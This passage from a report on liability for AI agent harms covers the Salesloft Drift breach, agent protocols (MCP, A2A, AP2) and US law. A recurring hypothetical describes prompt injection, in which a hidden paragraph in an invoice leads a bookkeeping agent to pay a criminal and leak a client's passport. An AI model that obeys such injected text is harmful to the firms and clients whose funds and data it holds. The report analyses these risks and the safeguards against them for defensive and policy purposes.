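Attackers can also deceive a person who sees only one request. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), a feed of notices the company has kept updating, warned in January 2026 that criminals were posing as IT support and tricking people into authorising malicious connected apps. One approval can give the attacker lasting access with no further prompts. These cases suggest that an approval step is weak when people can't tell from the screen what they are agreeing to. They provide little evidence of how quickly people tire of routine requests, because these employees faced a skilled deceiver.

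The bookkeeping employee would have that difficulty. A prompt that reads "Pay contractor $40,000, overdue balance" contains nothing obviously false. It would be far more useful if it also showed that the account number was new and that the firm's books contained no such debt. The vendor is usually better placed than the host to write the code that checks the payment against the books, because the vendor knows what the agent's records mean.

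Fewer approval prompts might also work better. The firm could let the agent pay known contractors at their usual accounts and require approval only for new accounts or large sums. A size limit alone is easy to evade, since a criminal who guesses that it is $5,000 will ask for $4,900. Requiring approval for new accounts covers payments of any amount, and if only one or two new accounts come up each week, the employee has time to phone the contractor.

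### What Agent 365 can record and block

An employee cannot supervise agents they don't know about, so some hosts now sell tools for finding and controlling agents across an organisation. Microsoft released Agent 365 for general business use in May 2026. It keeps a register of agents, including those that act on an employee's behalf and those with their own credentials. The register includes Microsoft's ready-made agents and agents from partners such as the customer service company Zendesk.

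It also covers some agents built elsewhere. At release, a test version could list agents on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and Microsoft said customers would soon be able to start, stop and delete them. Another early feature detected OpenClaw on employees' Windows computers and could block the common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to add more features in June, including a map of the accounts and cloud resources each of these local agents could reach, and a way to stop coding agents that tried to send out sensitive data.

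However, these controls do not cover all agents equally. The released version could limit agents to approved websites, filter risky file transfers and help block prompt injection, but Microsoft offered these network controls only for agents made with its Copilot Studio and agents on employees' own devices. A bookkeeping agent on the vendor's servers belongs to neither group. Agent 365 might list the agent and let the firm block it, yet be unable to show what happened when it read the invoice.

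Even a complete record might not have raised an alarm, because the agent had permission to make the payment. Monitoring would be more likely to catch the client's file if the tool could detect a passport and an unfamiliar address.

Agent 365 costs $15 a month for each person who uses, manages or sponsors agents. A property manager with twelve employees would pay $180 a month if all twelve needed a licence, and someone would still have to read the alerts. Large companies have security teams to do this, but a firm this small is more likely to depend on the safeguards the host turns on by default.

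Other tools monitor the connection instead of the agent. *Microsoft introduces security upgrades to tackle ShinyHunters* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft was improving its detection and control of outside apps that hold access tokens. This can help when the host cannot see the agent, because the customer's data still passes through an account that somebody can monitor. A breach in 2025 had shown the need for such monitoring.

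### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its vendor is Salesloft, a sales software company, and Salesforce offered it in its AppExchange directory. Many customers connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records, so Drift held access tokens for many companies' accounts.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the attackers had entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems until June. They then got into the cloud system that ran Drift and took the customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got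 into the GitHub account.

The attackers used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, concludes that the attackers mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems.

The attackers took Drift's tokens and connected to Salesforce from their own computers. They did not have to fool Drift's AI model, so training, filters and confirmation prompts made no difference. In the bookkeeping example, a thief who broke into the vendor's servers could likewise take the firm's tokens and read its files without sending an invoice.

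Customers could also have restricted access to their accounts by internet address. Drift connected to other services from a set of addresses known to Salesloft, so limiting access to those addresses might have blocked the attackers, who used rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. After the breach, Salesloft told its partners to treat any use of a Drift token from another address as suspect. Clari, a company now combined with Salesloft, has since recommended address restrictions to its own customers as simple and highly effective. But they might not have stopped intruders who could send requests through Drift's own system.

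### Who noticed, and who cut the connection?

Both companies say they detected the problem. Salesforce said its security teams had noticed unusual activity, while Salesloft told customers, "we detected a security issue in the Drift application". Both may be right, but the notices don't show which company acted first or what alerted them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its directory. This cut Drift off from Salesforce for every customer at once, but it came too late to protect the data, 12 days after the thefts began and two days after the last one Google had dated.

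Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift on its website, gave a detailed account of the attack as a deployer. On 17 August the attackers copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from other logs. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after withdrawing the tokens. Cloudflare finished telling its affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft. It had found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

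| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Intrusion at Salesloft begins |
| 8 August | Data thefts from Salesforce accounts begin |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce withdraw Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Salesforce disables Drift's connection, then all Salesloft connections |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
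| 7 September | Salesforce restores Salesloft's other connections, but not Drift's |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

The first response was also incomplete. On 20 August, Salesloft asked Drift's customers to sign in to Salesforce again, which would give Drift new tokens. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, so some customers may have reconnected a system that was not yet safe. Salesloft also told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. On 28 August, Google corrected this by confirming that the attackers had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens itself and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace.

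No single company could shut off all access. Salesloft could cancel the tokens it managed centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with their own keys and had to cancel each key with the service that issued it. Shutting off access also disrupted service for customers whose connections seemed safe. From 28 August to 7 September, users of Salesloft's main sales product could not exchange data with Salesforce, although Mandiant found no more than limited snooping in that product.

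Customers had trouble investigating too. Google advised them to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries the attackers had run, so they needed the host's help to learn what they had lost. Cloudflare warned that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be hard to capture.

### How many organisations did it affect?

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". Both statements can be true because Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) reports that Salesforce has about 150,000 customers, and 700 would be less than 0.5% of them.

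By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News. Many others may have had no duty to announce it, or may not have known. Elastic, a software company, received no notification but investigated because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce account was unaffected but the attackers might have had access to one email account. The figure of 700 is therefore the best available estimate of how many organisations were at risk, not a count of confirmed thefts.

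### What the companies said about responsibility

Salesforce emphasised that the attack did not come from a weakness in its core platform, and that "individual customers" had installed Drift. Google said that nobody had compromised Google Workspace itself, and directed questions to Salesloft or its customers. Both descriptions seem accurate, but they leave out the host's part in monitoring, even though the attackers took large amounts of data through Salesforce for at least ten days.

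Salesloft published the findings about its own systems and apologised for the disruption. Cloudflare accepted the most responsibility, although the break-in had happened at another company. "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use," it wrote, and it apologised for letting its customers down. The public apology included no offer of compensation, but it matches what those customers would probably expect, because they had given their information to Cloudflare and may never have heard of Drift.

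The lawsuits are at an early stage. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action against both AppFolio and the vendor, Salesloft, in a Georgia federal court. It was brought on behalf of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with real estate businesses that used AppFolio's software. They allege that the August breach exposed their personal information. Their position is close to that of the property firm's client, whose passport leaked through a product the client hadn't chosen.

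Salesforce faces a larger group of lawsuits, but much of that litigation concerns other thefts in 2025, in which attackers deceived customers' employees. Security Boulevard counted at least 14 suits by September, in which plaintiffs argued that Salesforce should have had better security around its platform. In its December *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which groups related federal lawsuits, refused to bring 41 cases about stolen Salesforce data before one judge. The panel found that each attack had targeted a customer directly and had not exploited Salesforce itself. It also noted that most of the complaints didn't mention Salesforce. The order did not decide who was liable.

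A California judge combined 13 class actions against Salesforce on 9 January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). On 22 May, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the combined case. A hearing on that request is scheduled for 29 October 2026, according to the docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

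### The same weakness in 2026

Attackers used a similar route into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and other software. Trend Micro traced the attack to malware that infected another company, Context.ai, in about February 2026. The attackers used Context.ai's access tokens for Google Workspace to get into Vercel's internal systems, where they reached settings belonging to a limited number of customer projects. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and named Context.ai as the outside company involved.

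In June, attackers broke into the system that connected Klue, a market research service, to its customers' sales software. Millward (2026) reported in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* that they reached data in Salesforce and other products. Klue noticed the intrusion on 12 June and told customers privately before its chief executive disclosed it publicly a week later. The customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium, which presumably knew far more about the risks of connected software than the owner of a property firm would.

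## What do agent protocols settle about responsibility?

The safeguards around a running agent often belong to several companies, whose software needs a common format for exchanging requests. Hosts increasingly rely on published protocols for this. A protocol can require a program to prove its identity, or to ask the user before acting, so it could settle some questions that the hosts' contracts leave open. The main protocols are MCP, which connects an AI application to tools; Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents hand work to one another; and a newer group for payments. They can record a good deal about who asked for what, but they leave the question of who bears a loss almost entirely to contracts and the law.

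### How MCP passes on a request

MCP involves an application, a client and a server. The application is the product the user sees, such as Claude or ChatGPT. MCP's documents call it the "host", but this report uses that word for the company that owns the product. The client is the part of the application that manages a connection to the server, which is the vendor's program.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's host uses its own model with a vendor's tools. The client first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. For a payment tool, the inputs might be a payee, an account number and an amount. The application gives this list to the model. When the employee asks for help with the week's invoices, the model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends the call, the server makes the payment, and the client passes the result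 back to the model.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", so the employee never has to pick the payment tool. The vendor can also change the list of tools over time. A server that supports notifications should notify subscribed clients of changes, but the rules include no step for approving new tools, so hosts have to add their own checks.

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next for 30 March 2027. The July version removed sessions, in which client and server identified themselves once at the start. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request is independent, and both sides should give their names every time. But each side supplies its own name, and a server's name may not be unique. The names help developers sort through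 records but are weak evidence of who sent a request.

### Who must do what

In the MCP specification, the capitalized word MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can depart from for a good reason.

MCP's provisions on consent are mostly recommendations. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. MCP clients SHOULD also show the user what they are about to send to a server, and SHOULD log tool use for audits. If the bookkeeping host had followed the advice to show outgoing data, the client's passport would have appeared on the employee's screen before it left the firm.

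A July 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview has stricter wording. It tells applications that they "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the overview makes the word binding only in capitals. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A host that let the agent pay without asking the user would be ignoring MCP's advice, but its product would still work with other companies' servers.

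Vendors have firmer duties. Their servers MUST check their inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call them and clean up their outputs. An honest vendor could meet all these requirements and still send the $40,000, because the account number was valid and the firm had given the agent access.

Sign-in is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but its *Authorization* document (2026) sets detailed rules for developers who support it. The server refuses the first request and should indicate which permissions it needs. The application then sends the user to a sign-in page, which the vendor or another company may run, and attaches the resulting access token to every request.

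The application MUST specify which server a token is for, and a server MUST reject tokens meant for any other server. A token for the firm's shared files therefore shouldn't open its payment account. Applications SHOULD also request only the permissions they need. If an agent with permission only to read files tries to change one, the server SHOULD refuse and name the missing permission. The application can then ask the user for it. A careful developer could let the agent read invoices from the first day and request permission to pay them separately.

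These rules wouldn't have stopped the thieves in the Drift breach from using stolen tokens on the services that had issued them, since such a token normally works for anyone who holds it. They also provide no way to tell a payment the employee wanted from one prompted by a hidden paragraph. Maxim Zavodchik, a senior director of threat research at the internet company Akamai, told SecurityWeek that with the July changes, critical security boundaries depend entirely on how developers implement them.

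MCP's maintainers are also working on an optional extension for sending files, which they hope to finish by the end of 2026. They wrote on the MCP blog in November that the application asks the user for approval before it sends a file. If no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the file is sent. Someone has to write that policy, and a twelve-person firm will probably keep the host's default.

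### Why a tool annotation is only a claim

A tool annotation is the vendor's own statement about its tool. MCP has the labels OpenAI requires, for read-only, destructive and outward-reaching tools, and another for whether the application can safely repeat a call, according to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026). If the vendor omits an annotation, the application is supposed to assume the riskiest case. The maintainers report that many servers have no annotations and that applications vary in how strictly they follow these cautious defaults.

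MCP has no way to compare an annotation with what the program does. "An untrusted server can lie," the maintainers wrote, and one that claims only to read files can delete them. Clients MUST therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But each client has its own rule for which servers to trust, and most treat a server as trusted once it is installed. The bookkeeping firm's owner installed the agent because it was in the host's directory, and the host's software then treated the agent as trusted because the owner had installed it.

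Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original discussion how an application could use a label it cannot trust. The best answer is probably that some applications have reason to trust the label, for example when a company runs its own servers. For other applications, the maintainers recommend technical limits, such as network controls, wherever a customer needs a guarantee.

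Even accurate annotations are limited, because each one describes a single tool. Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. The bookkeeping agent has all three abilities, even if every one of its tools is correctly labelled. People also combine tools from several vendors in one conversation, so the danger may come from a combination that no vendor chose.

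The company that owns the application is best placed to notice such a combination. In March, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity by people at GitHub and OpenAI. Such labels could let an application tighten its approval rules once the agent had read a stranger's document. The employee would then have had to approve sending the file, even if the firm normally let the agent send email freely.

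### The open MCP Registry

The MCP Registry is a public list of MCP servers, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the MCP directory PulseMCP. It holds each server's description and location, but not the program itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry is still a preview and exists mainly to supply data to other directories, which can add their own checks and ratings.

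To publish under a Model Context Protocol name, a vendor must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain that matches it. Someone who signs in to GitHub as "alice" can use names that begin with "io.github.alice", and the owner of example.com can use names that begin with "com.example". This makes it hard to publish under another company's domain, but it doesn't establish the vendor's legal name or address, and a criminal can register a domain that looks like a well-known company's. ClawHub also required a GitHub account, but that did not stop the ClawHavoc attackers.

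The Registry leaves security scanning to the services that store the programs and to the directories that copy its list. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they deliberately leave up servers with security vulnerabilities. The bookkeeping agent's weakness would not be grounds for removal even if somebody reported it.

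When the maintainers remove a server, they mark it as deleted but normally leave its description available. Other directories may then drop the server, but they might check for changes only once an hour or less often. A customer who has already connected the server stays connected.

OpenAI and Anthropic run directories for their own customers, apply their own listing rules and can disconnect a product from their applications. The Registry has no such customers and no control over any connection, but its operators take the same position on responsibility as the two companies. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) states that the Registry's operators are "not responsible for any MCP servers" and recommends that users evaluate each one.

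The Registry's operators expect directories to check for danger, but a directory's operators might treat a listing in the official Registry as a good sign. If neither group checks what the server does, the only thing anyone has verified is a GitHub account.

### How A2A hands over a job

A2A is for agents that run on different companies' systems. Suppose the employee asks the host's assistant to deal with the week's invoices, and the vendor's bookkeeping agent runs elsewhere. The assistant first reads the vendor's Agent Card, a published file that identifies the agent and describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to sign in.

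The assistant then sends a message containing the request and perhaps the invoices. The bookkeeping agent opens a task with its own ID and reports the task's state as it works, and it can ask for more information. When it finishes, it returns the result, which A2A calls an artifact, in this case a list of paid bills.

The vendor can sign the card so that the assistant can detect changes to it. AG2's *Card Signing*, the guide to this feature in an open-source toolkit for building agents, explains that an attacker who substitutes a false card can send the assistant's requests to another computer, remove the sign-in requirement or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have. But the toolkit makes both signing and checking optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the software company API7, likewise reports that under the specification vendors may sign their cards and clients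 should verify any signature.

A valid signature on an A2A card shows that someone with a particular key approved the card and that nobody has altered it since. The host still has to find out whose key it is and whether that company deserves trust. The signature also doesn't prove that the agent does what the card describes, so the card has much the same weakness as an MCP annotation.

A2A also lets the receiving agent keep its workings private, described in the A2A specification as "opaque execution". The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the sending agent does not see the receiving agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets vendors protect their trade secrets and lets agents built in different ways work together.

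For the bookkeeping firm, this privacy would hide the fact that matters most, which is that the agent had read a hidden paragraph and obeyed it. The host's record of the messages would not show this, and only the vendor could know it, if it had kept its logs.

### Payment protocols and the signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed to prove what a user allowed an agent to buy. The proof is a mandate, a digital document signed with a secret key so that others can check who signed it and detect any change. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of using it.

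If the user is present, the agent assembles an order and the seller signs it. The agent then sends the order to a "trusted surface", a screen for approving purchases that must run on ordinary software, not a language model. The user signs a Checkout Mandate, which shows the seller what the user agreed to buy, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment. A code ties both mandates to that exact order and would no longer match if anyone changed the price. The seller and the payment companies check the mandates and issue signed receipts.

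If the user is away, they sign limits in advance, such as a budget, along with a key that identifies the agent. The agent later signs the final order. The seller and payment companies must check that the order falls within the limits, again with ordinary code. AP2 accounts for the possibility that the agent has been misled, and describes the agent itself as "a potential attacker".

The bookkeeping payment wouldn't fit easily into AP2 today, because the initial version described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is for credit and debit cards, with real-time bank transfers on the roadmap. If AP2 did apply and the owner had signed a limit of $5,000 per bill, the check would have stopped the $40,000 payment however convincing the hidden paragraph was. But with a $50,000 limit and no list of approved payees, the payment would have passed every check.

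If the employee had been present and signed, the mandate would have recorded that the firm approved a $40,000 payment to the criminal's account. That record would be accurate, and it would help the payment company and the vendor much more than the firm. It would not show that the employee had relied on a false summary from the agent. AP2 also does not cover the leak of the client's file, which was never part of a purchase.

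The older version 0.1 of AP2 comes closest to assigning losses. It says accountability should usually fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on an AI agent only if the agent made a wrong decision that mattered. An agent has no money, so a company behind it would have to pay, but this principle doesn't specify whether that would be the vendor, the host or the model provider.

The same version of AP2 covers several kinds of dispute. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user signs the order anyway, the signed order shows that the user could have seen the mistake. If the agent buys the wrong shoes on its own, comparing the order with the user's limits reveals the error. AP2 describes this as guidance and "not a binding contract of any kind", because each payment network sets its own liability rules.

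Version 0.2 leaves dispute procedures and evidence retention periods outside its scope. It also doesn't cover an agent passing its mandate to another agent, which would matter if the host's assistant had the firm's approval and then gave the job to the vendor's agent.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. In its original design, ChatGPT sends the order to the seller, who can decline it or accept it and charge the customer through the seller's own payment company. ChatGPT also passes on a payment token limited to one seller, a maximum amount and a time period. The token is a payment company's record of those limits, whereas an AP2 mandate can carry the user's own signature.

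The seller remains the "merchant of record", the business that legally makes the sale, and handles refunds and card disputes much as for any other online order. This works reasonably well when an honest shop sends the wrong shoes, but it helps little when the seller is the criminal, as in the bookkeeping example. The firm would then depend on whatever protection its bank or card company offers.

### Who writes the rules

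Anthropic created MCP and Google created A2A, but neither company now owns its protocol alone. Both projects belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. A2A, now at version 1.0, moved there on 17 August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A. Techzine reports that the foundation has a Governing Board for strategy and budget and a separate Technical Committee. The foundation isn't a party to a customer's contract with a host or vendor, so a firm that loses money has no obvious claim against it.

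Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. Two of the alliance's working groups, one on how agents prove their identity and one on payments, will continue the work.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents and asked for comments. It proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing sign-in standards to agents. Better identity standards would help a firm prove which agent acted and on whose behalf, but not whether the vendor should have tested the agent more carefully. NIST's guidance is also generally voluntary for private companies.

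### Evidence and responsibility compared

| | Who is identified | What authority is recorded | What evidence can survive | Who can revoke access | What it settles about losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | The user, if the server requires sign-in; client and server name themselves | Permissions attached to the access token | Logs, if the application or vendor keeps them | The service that issued the token | Nothing |
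| MCP Registry | Whoever controls a GitHub account or domain | None | The listing, usually even after removal | Maintainers can delist a server but not disconnect it | Disclaims responsibility |
| A2A | The holder of the key, if the card is signed | The request, and whatever sign-in the agent requires | Task number, states, messages and result | Whoever controls sign-in; the sender can ask to cancel a task | Nothing |
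| AP2 | The user or agent that signs, and the seller | An exact purchase, or limits on future ones | Signed mandates and receipts | Payment companies can refuse a payment; limits can expire | Non-binding examples; payment networks decide |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The seller and the payment company | One seller, a maximum amount and an expiry date | Order and payment records | The payment company; the token also expires | Seller keeps its usual duties; card rules and contracts decide |

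These protocols supply evidence about responsibility and assign specific tasks, but none of them contains a binding rule about who compensates whom. An MCP server that accepts a token meant for another service has broken a clear rule, and so has a seller who ships an AP2 order without checking the mandate. If that failure causes a loss, the injured party can point to a specific duty and the company that neglected it.

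The summary also overstates how much evidence the protocols provide. MCP only recommends that applications keep logs, and A2A allows agents to withhold their reasoning. AP2 has the strongest records, but they cover only the purchase, not what led up to it. None of the protocols requires anyone to record the point at which the model treated part of an invoice as an instruction, so a firm that wants such a record would have to get the vendor or host to promise one.

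Contracts can also turn a protocol's technical duties into financial ones. Card networks did this with chip cards. In the United States, a shop that had not installed chip readers by October 2015 generally became liable for counterfeit-card fraud that a reader would have prevented. The chip standard set out how the card and reader should communicate, while the networks' own rules imposed the liability. A payment network could similarly make sellers liable if they skip AP2's checks. MCP has no such network, so each host would have to write a similar rule into its own terms.

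## Who is liable for the harm under United States law?

In the United States, losses that the contracts don't settle fall mainly under state law, and no federal statute assigns liability for losses caused by AI agents. The bookkeeping incident would probably lead to two disputes, one over the firm's $40,000 and one over the client's leaked file. The firm lost only money, through software it had allowed to make payments, whereas the client never chose the software.

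Nobody can sue the agent itself. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the insurance actuary Li considers it beyond serious dispute that agents are tools and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit calls responsibility for agents unsettled. Both can be right. Some person or company must answer for the agent, but courts have barely begun to decide which one is liable when several companies built and ran it.

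### The firm as principal

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. If courts apply the same rules to software, the firm is the principal. Frankfurt Kurnit describes three ways an agent's act can bind the principal. The principal may have given actual authority, for example by switching on a permission. The principal may have done something that leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has authority. Or the principal may learn of an unauthorised act and knowingly keep the benefit.

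The firm gave its agent actual authority to pay bills, though it can argue that this didn't extend to a bill nobody owed. Even then, the bank, unlike the criminal, can claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that covers most business bank transfers, generally makes a bank refund a payment its customer did not authorise, but it binds the customer to payments made by an agent with authority. The bank can usually rely on the account number even if the name beside it belongs to the real contractor, unless it knows that the name and number don't match. The firm will therefore probably bear the $40,000 loss unless it can recover the money from the vendor or the host.

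The client might also sue the firm under agency law. An employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so it is unclear whether the same rule applies. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose essay Li cites, would hold the people or companies in the principal's position responsible, because AI agents have no intentions.

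A Canadian tribunal took a similar view when it held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. American courts don't have to follow that decision, and it didn't address a host platform's liability because the chatbot was on the airline's own website.

### When the vendor is the agent

A software company can also be an agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which sells employers software for screening applications. Federal job discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California let the claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

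The case has since grown, but the court has not decided who is right. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called that argument "odd" because it could expose the company to the laws of every state.

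On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up the age claim and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each employer chose whether to switch them on, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from employers that had not enabled the features. The court has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027.

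A vendor or host might make the same defence in the bookkeeping case by arguing that the firm switched on payments and chose the settings. That argument is weaker when the software decides which invoices to pay. But *Mobley* depends on statutes that expressly mention agents, and no such statute covers fraudulent invoices, so the firm or the client could use the case mostly as an analogy.

### Negligence

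A negligence claim does not require a legal agency relationship. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and caused a loss that the law compensates. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how a business chose its AI vendor, tested and monitored the agent, kept people involved and responded to incidents. Here, the firm using the agent gave it access to both money and client files after perhaps a few minutes' thought. The vendor may never have tested the agent with hidden text, and the host may have reviewed it without trying a single hostile document.

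As industry practice improves, courts may treat conduct that seems reasonable today as careless. Prompt injection is already well known, so a vendor selling a payment agent in late 2026 would have trouble calling the attack unforeseeable. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took care or that someone else was at fault. A host that only listed the agent might not have done any of the three, but it would still have difficulty blaming the agent's autonomy for its own failure to check the agent.

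Most states also have an economic loss rule, which restricts negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. The firm could sue the vendor for negligence much more easily if the agent had physically damaged its office.

The client may have a stronger claim. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that an employer had to take reasonable care of employees' personal data stored on its internet-connected computers. The economic loss rule did not bar the claim, and the theft of the data by criminals did not excuse the employer. A client could argue that the property firm owed a similar duty. That argument is harder to make against the vendor, and harder still against the host, because neither collected the passport from the client. States differ on whether such a duty exists.

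The host's own review might give the firm a way around the economic loss rule. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes. The court rejected her separate claim that the publisher was liable even if it hadn't been careless. She was physically injured, but courts also allow some negligent misrepresentation claims for money lost by relying on carelessly supplied business information. The firm could argue that a "Verified" badge was such information. The host would answer that the badge was accurate, because its help pages explained that verification isn't a security audit.

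A jury can divide fault among several careless parties. Suppose it values the client's loss at $30,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the firm and 20% to the host. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the host owes $6,000, and the client cannot collect the vendor's $15,000 share if the vendor is bankrupt. In a state with full joint liability, the client can collect all $30,000 from the host, which must then pursue the others for their shares. Some states also let juries assign part of the fault to a criminal who has not been caught, which can leave the client with even less.

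### Product liability and the Amazon cases

Under strict liability, a company in the business of selling a product must pay for injuries that a defect causes, even if it took every care. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a plaintiff might call an agent defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions, and expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible. The bookkeeping agent clearly could have been designed more safely, for example by holding every payment to a new account for approval. A plaintiff could also claim that the vendor failed to warn customers about hidden instructions.

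State courts disagree about whether a marketplace counts as a seller. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), Angela Bolger had bought a replacement laptop battery from an outside company on Amazon, and it exploded and burned her. The California Court of Appeal held that strict liability could apply to Amazon because it had placed itself between seller and buyer by storing the battery, taking payment, shipping it in Amazon packaging and controlling the terms of the sale. Such a company can press sellers to make safer products and can spread the cost of injuries. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), the same court's Los Angeles division applied strict liability to a hoverboard that the outside seller had shipped directly, so liability did not depend on Amazon having stored the product.

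The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021). A toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control that an outside seller offered on Amazon. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the court held that it was not a "seller" under the Texas product liability statute because it had never held legal ownership of the remote and then given it up. Ohio's Supreme Court had ruled for Amazon the year before, in a case about caffeine powder.

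Agent hosts resemble Amazon in some of the ways that mattered in California. They attract the customers, set the listing rules and demand indemnities from vendors. If the agent runs on the host's computers, the host also handles the product, somewhat as Amazon handled the battery. But a host that charges a general subscription and takes no payment for a particular agent plays a smaller part in the sale. The Texas test is hard to apply to software because vendors normally license software without giving up ownership, so a literal reading might not count even the vendor as a seller.

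Neither rule would help the bookkeeping firm much, because strict liability generally covers injuries to people and damage to other property, not a bad payment. A leaked passport also doesn't fit these categories well. The Amazon cases would be more relevant if an agent controlled a building's heating or ordered a tenant's medicine.

### Google's position in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the developer of an AI system, not a marketplace. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had heavily used the Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. At that stage, she accepted that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

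Garcia also sued Google as a component supplier. The supplier of a part that is not itself defective is usually not liable for a defective finished product, but it can be if it substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design. Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google was sufficiently involved in integrating its AI technology into Character.AI. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so nobody proved those allegations at trial and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

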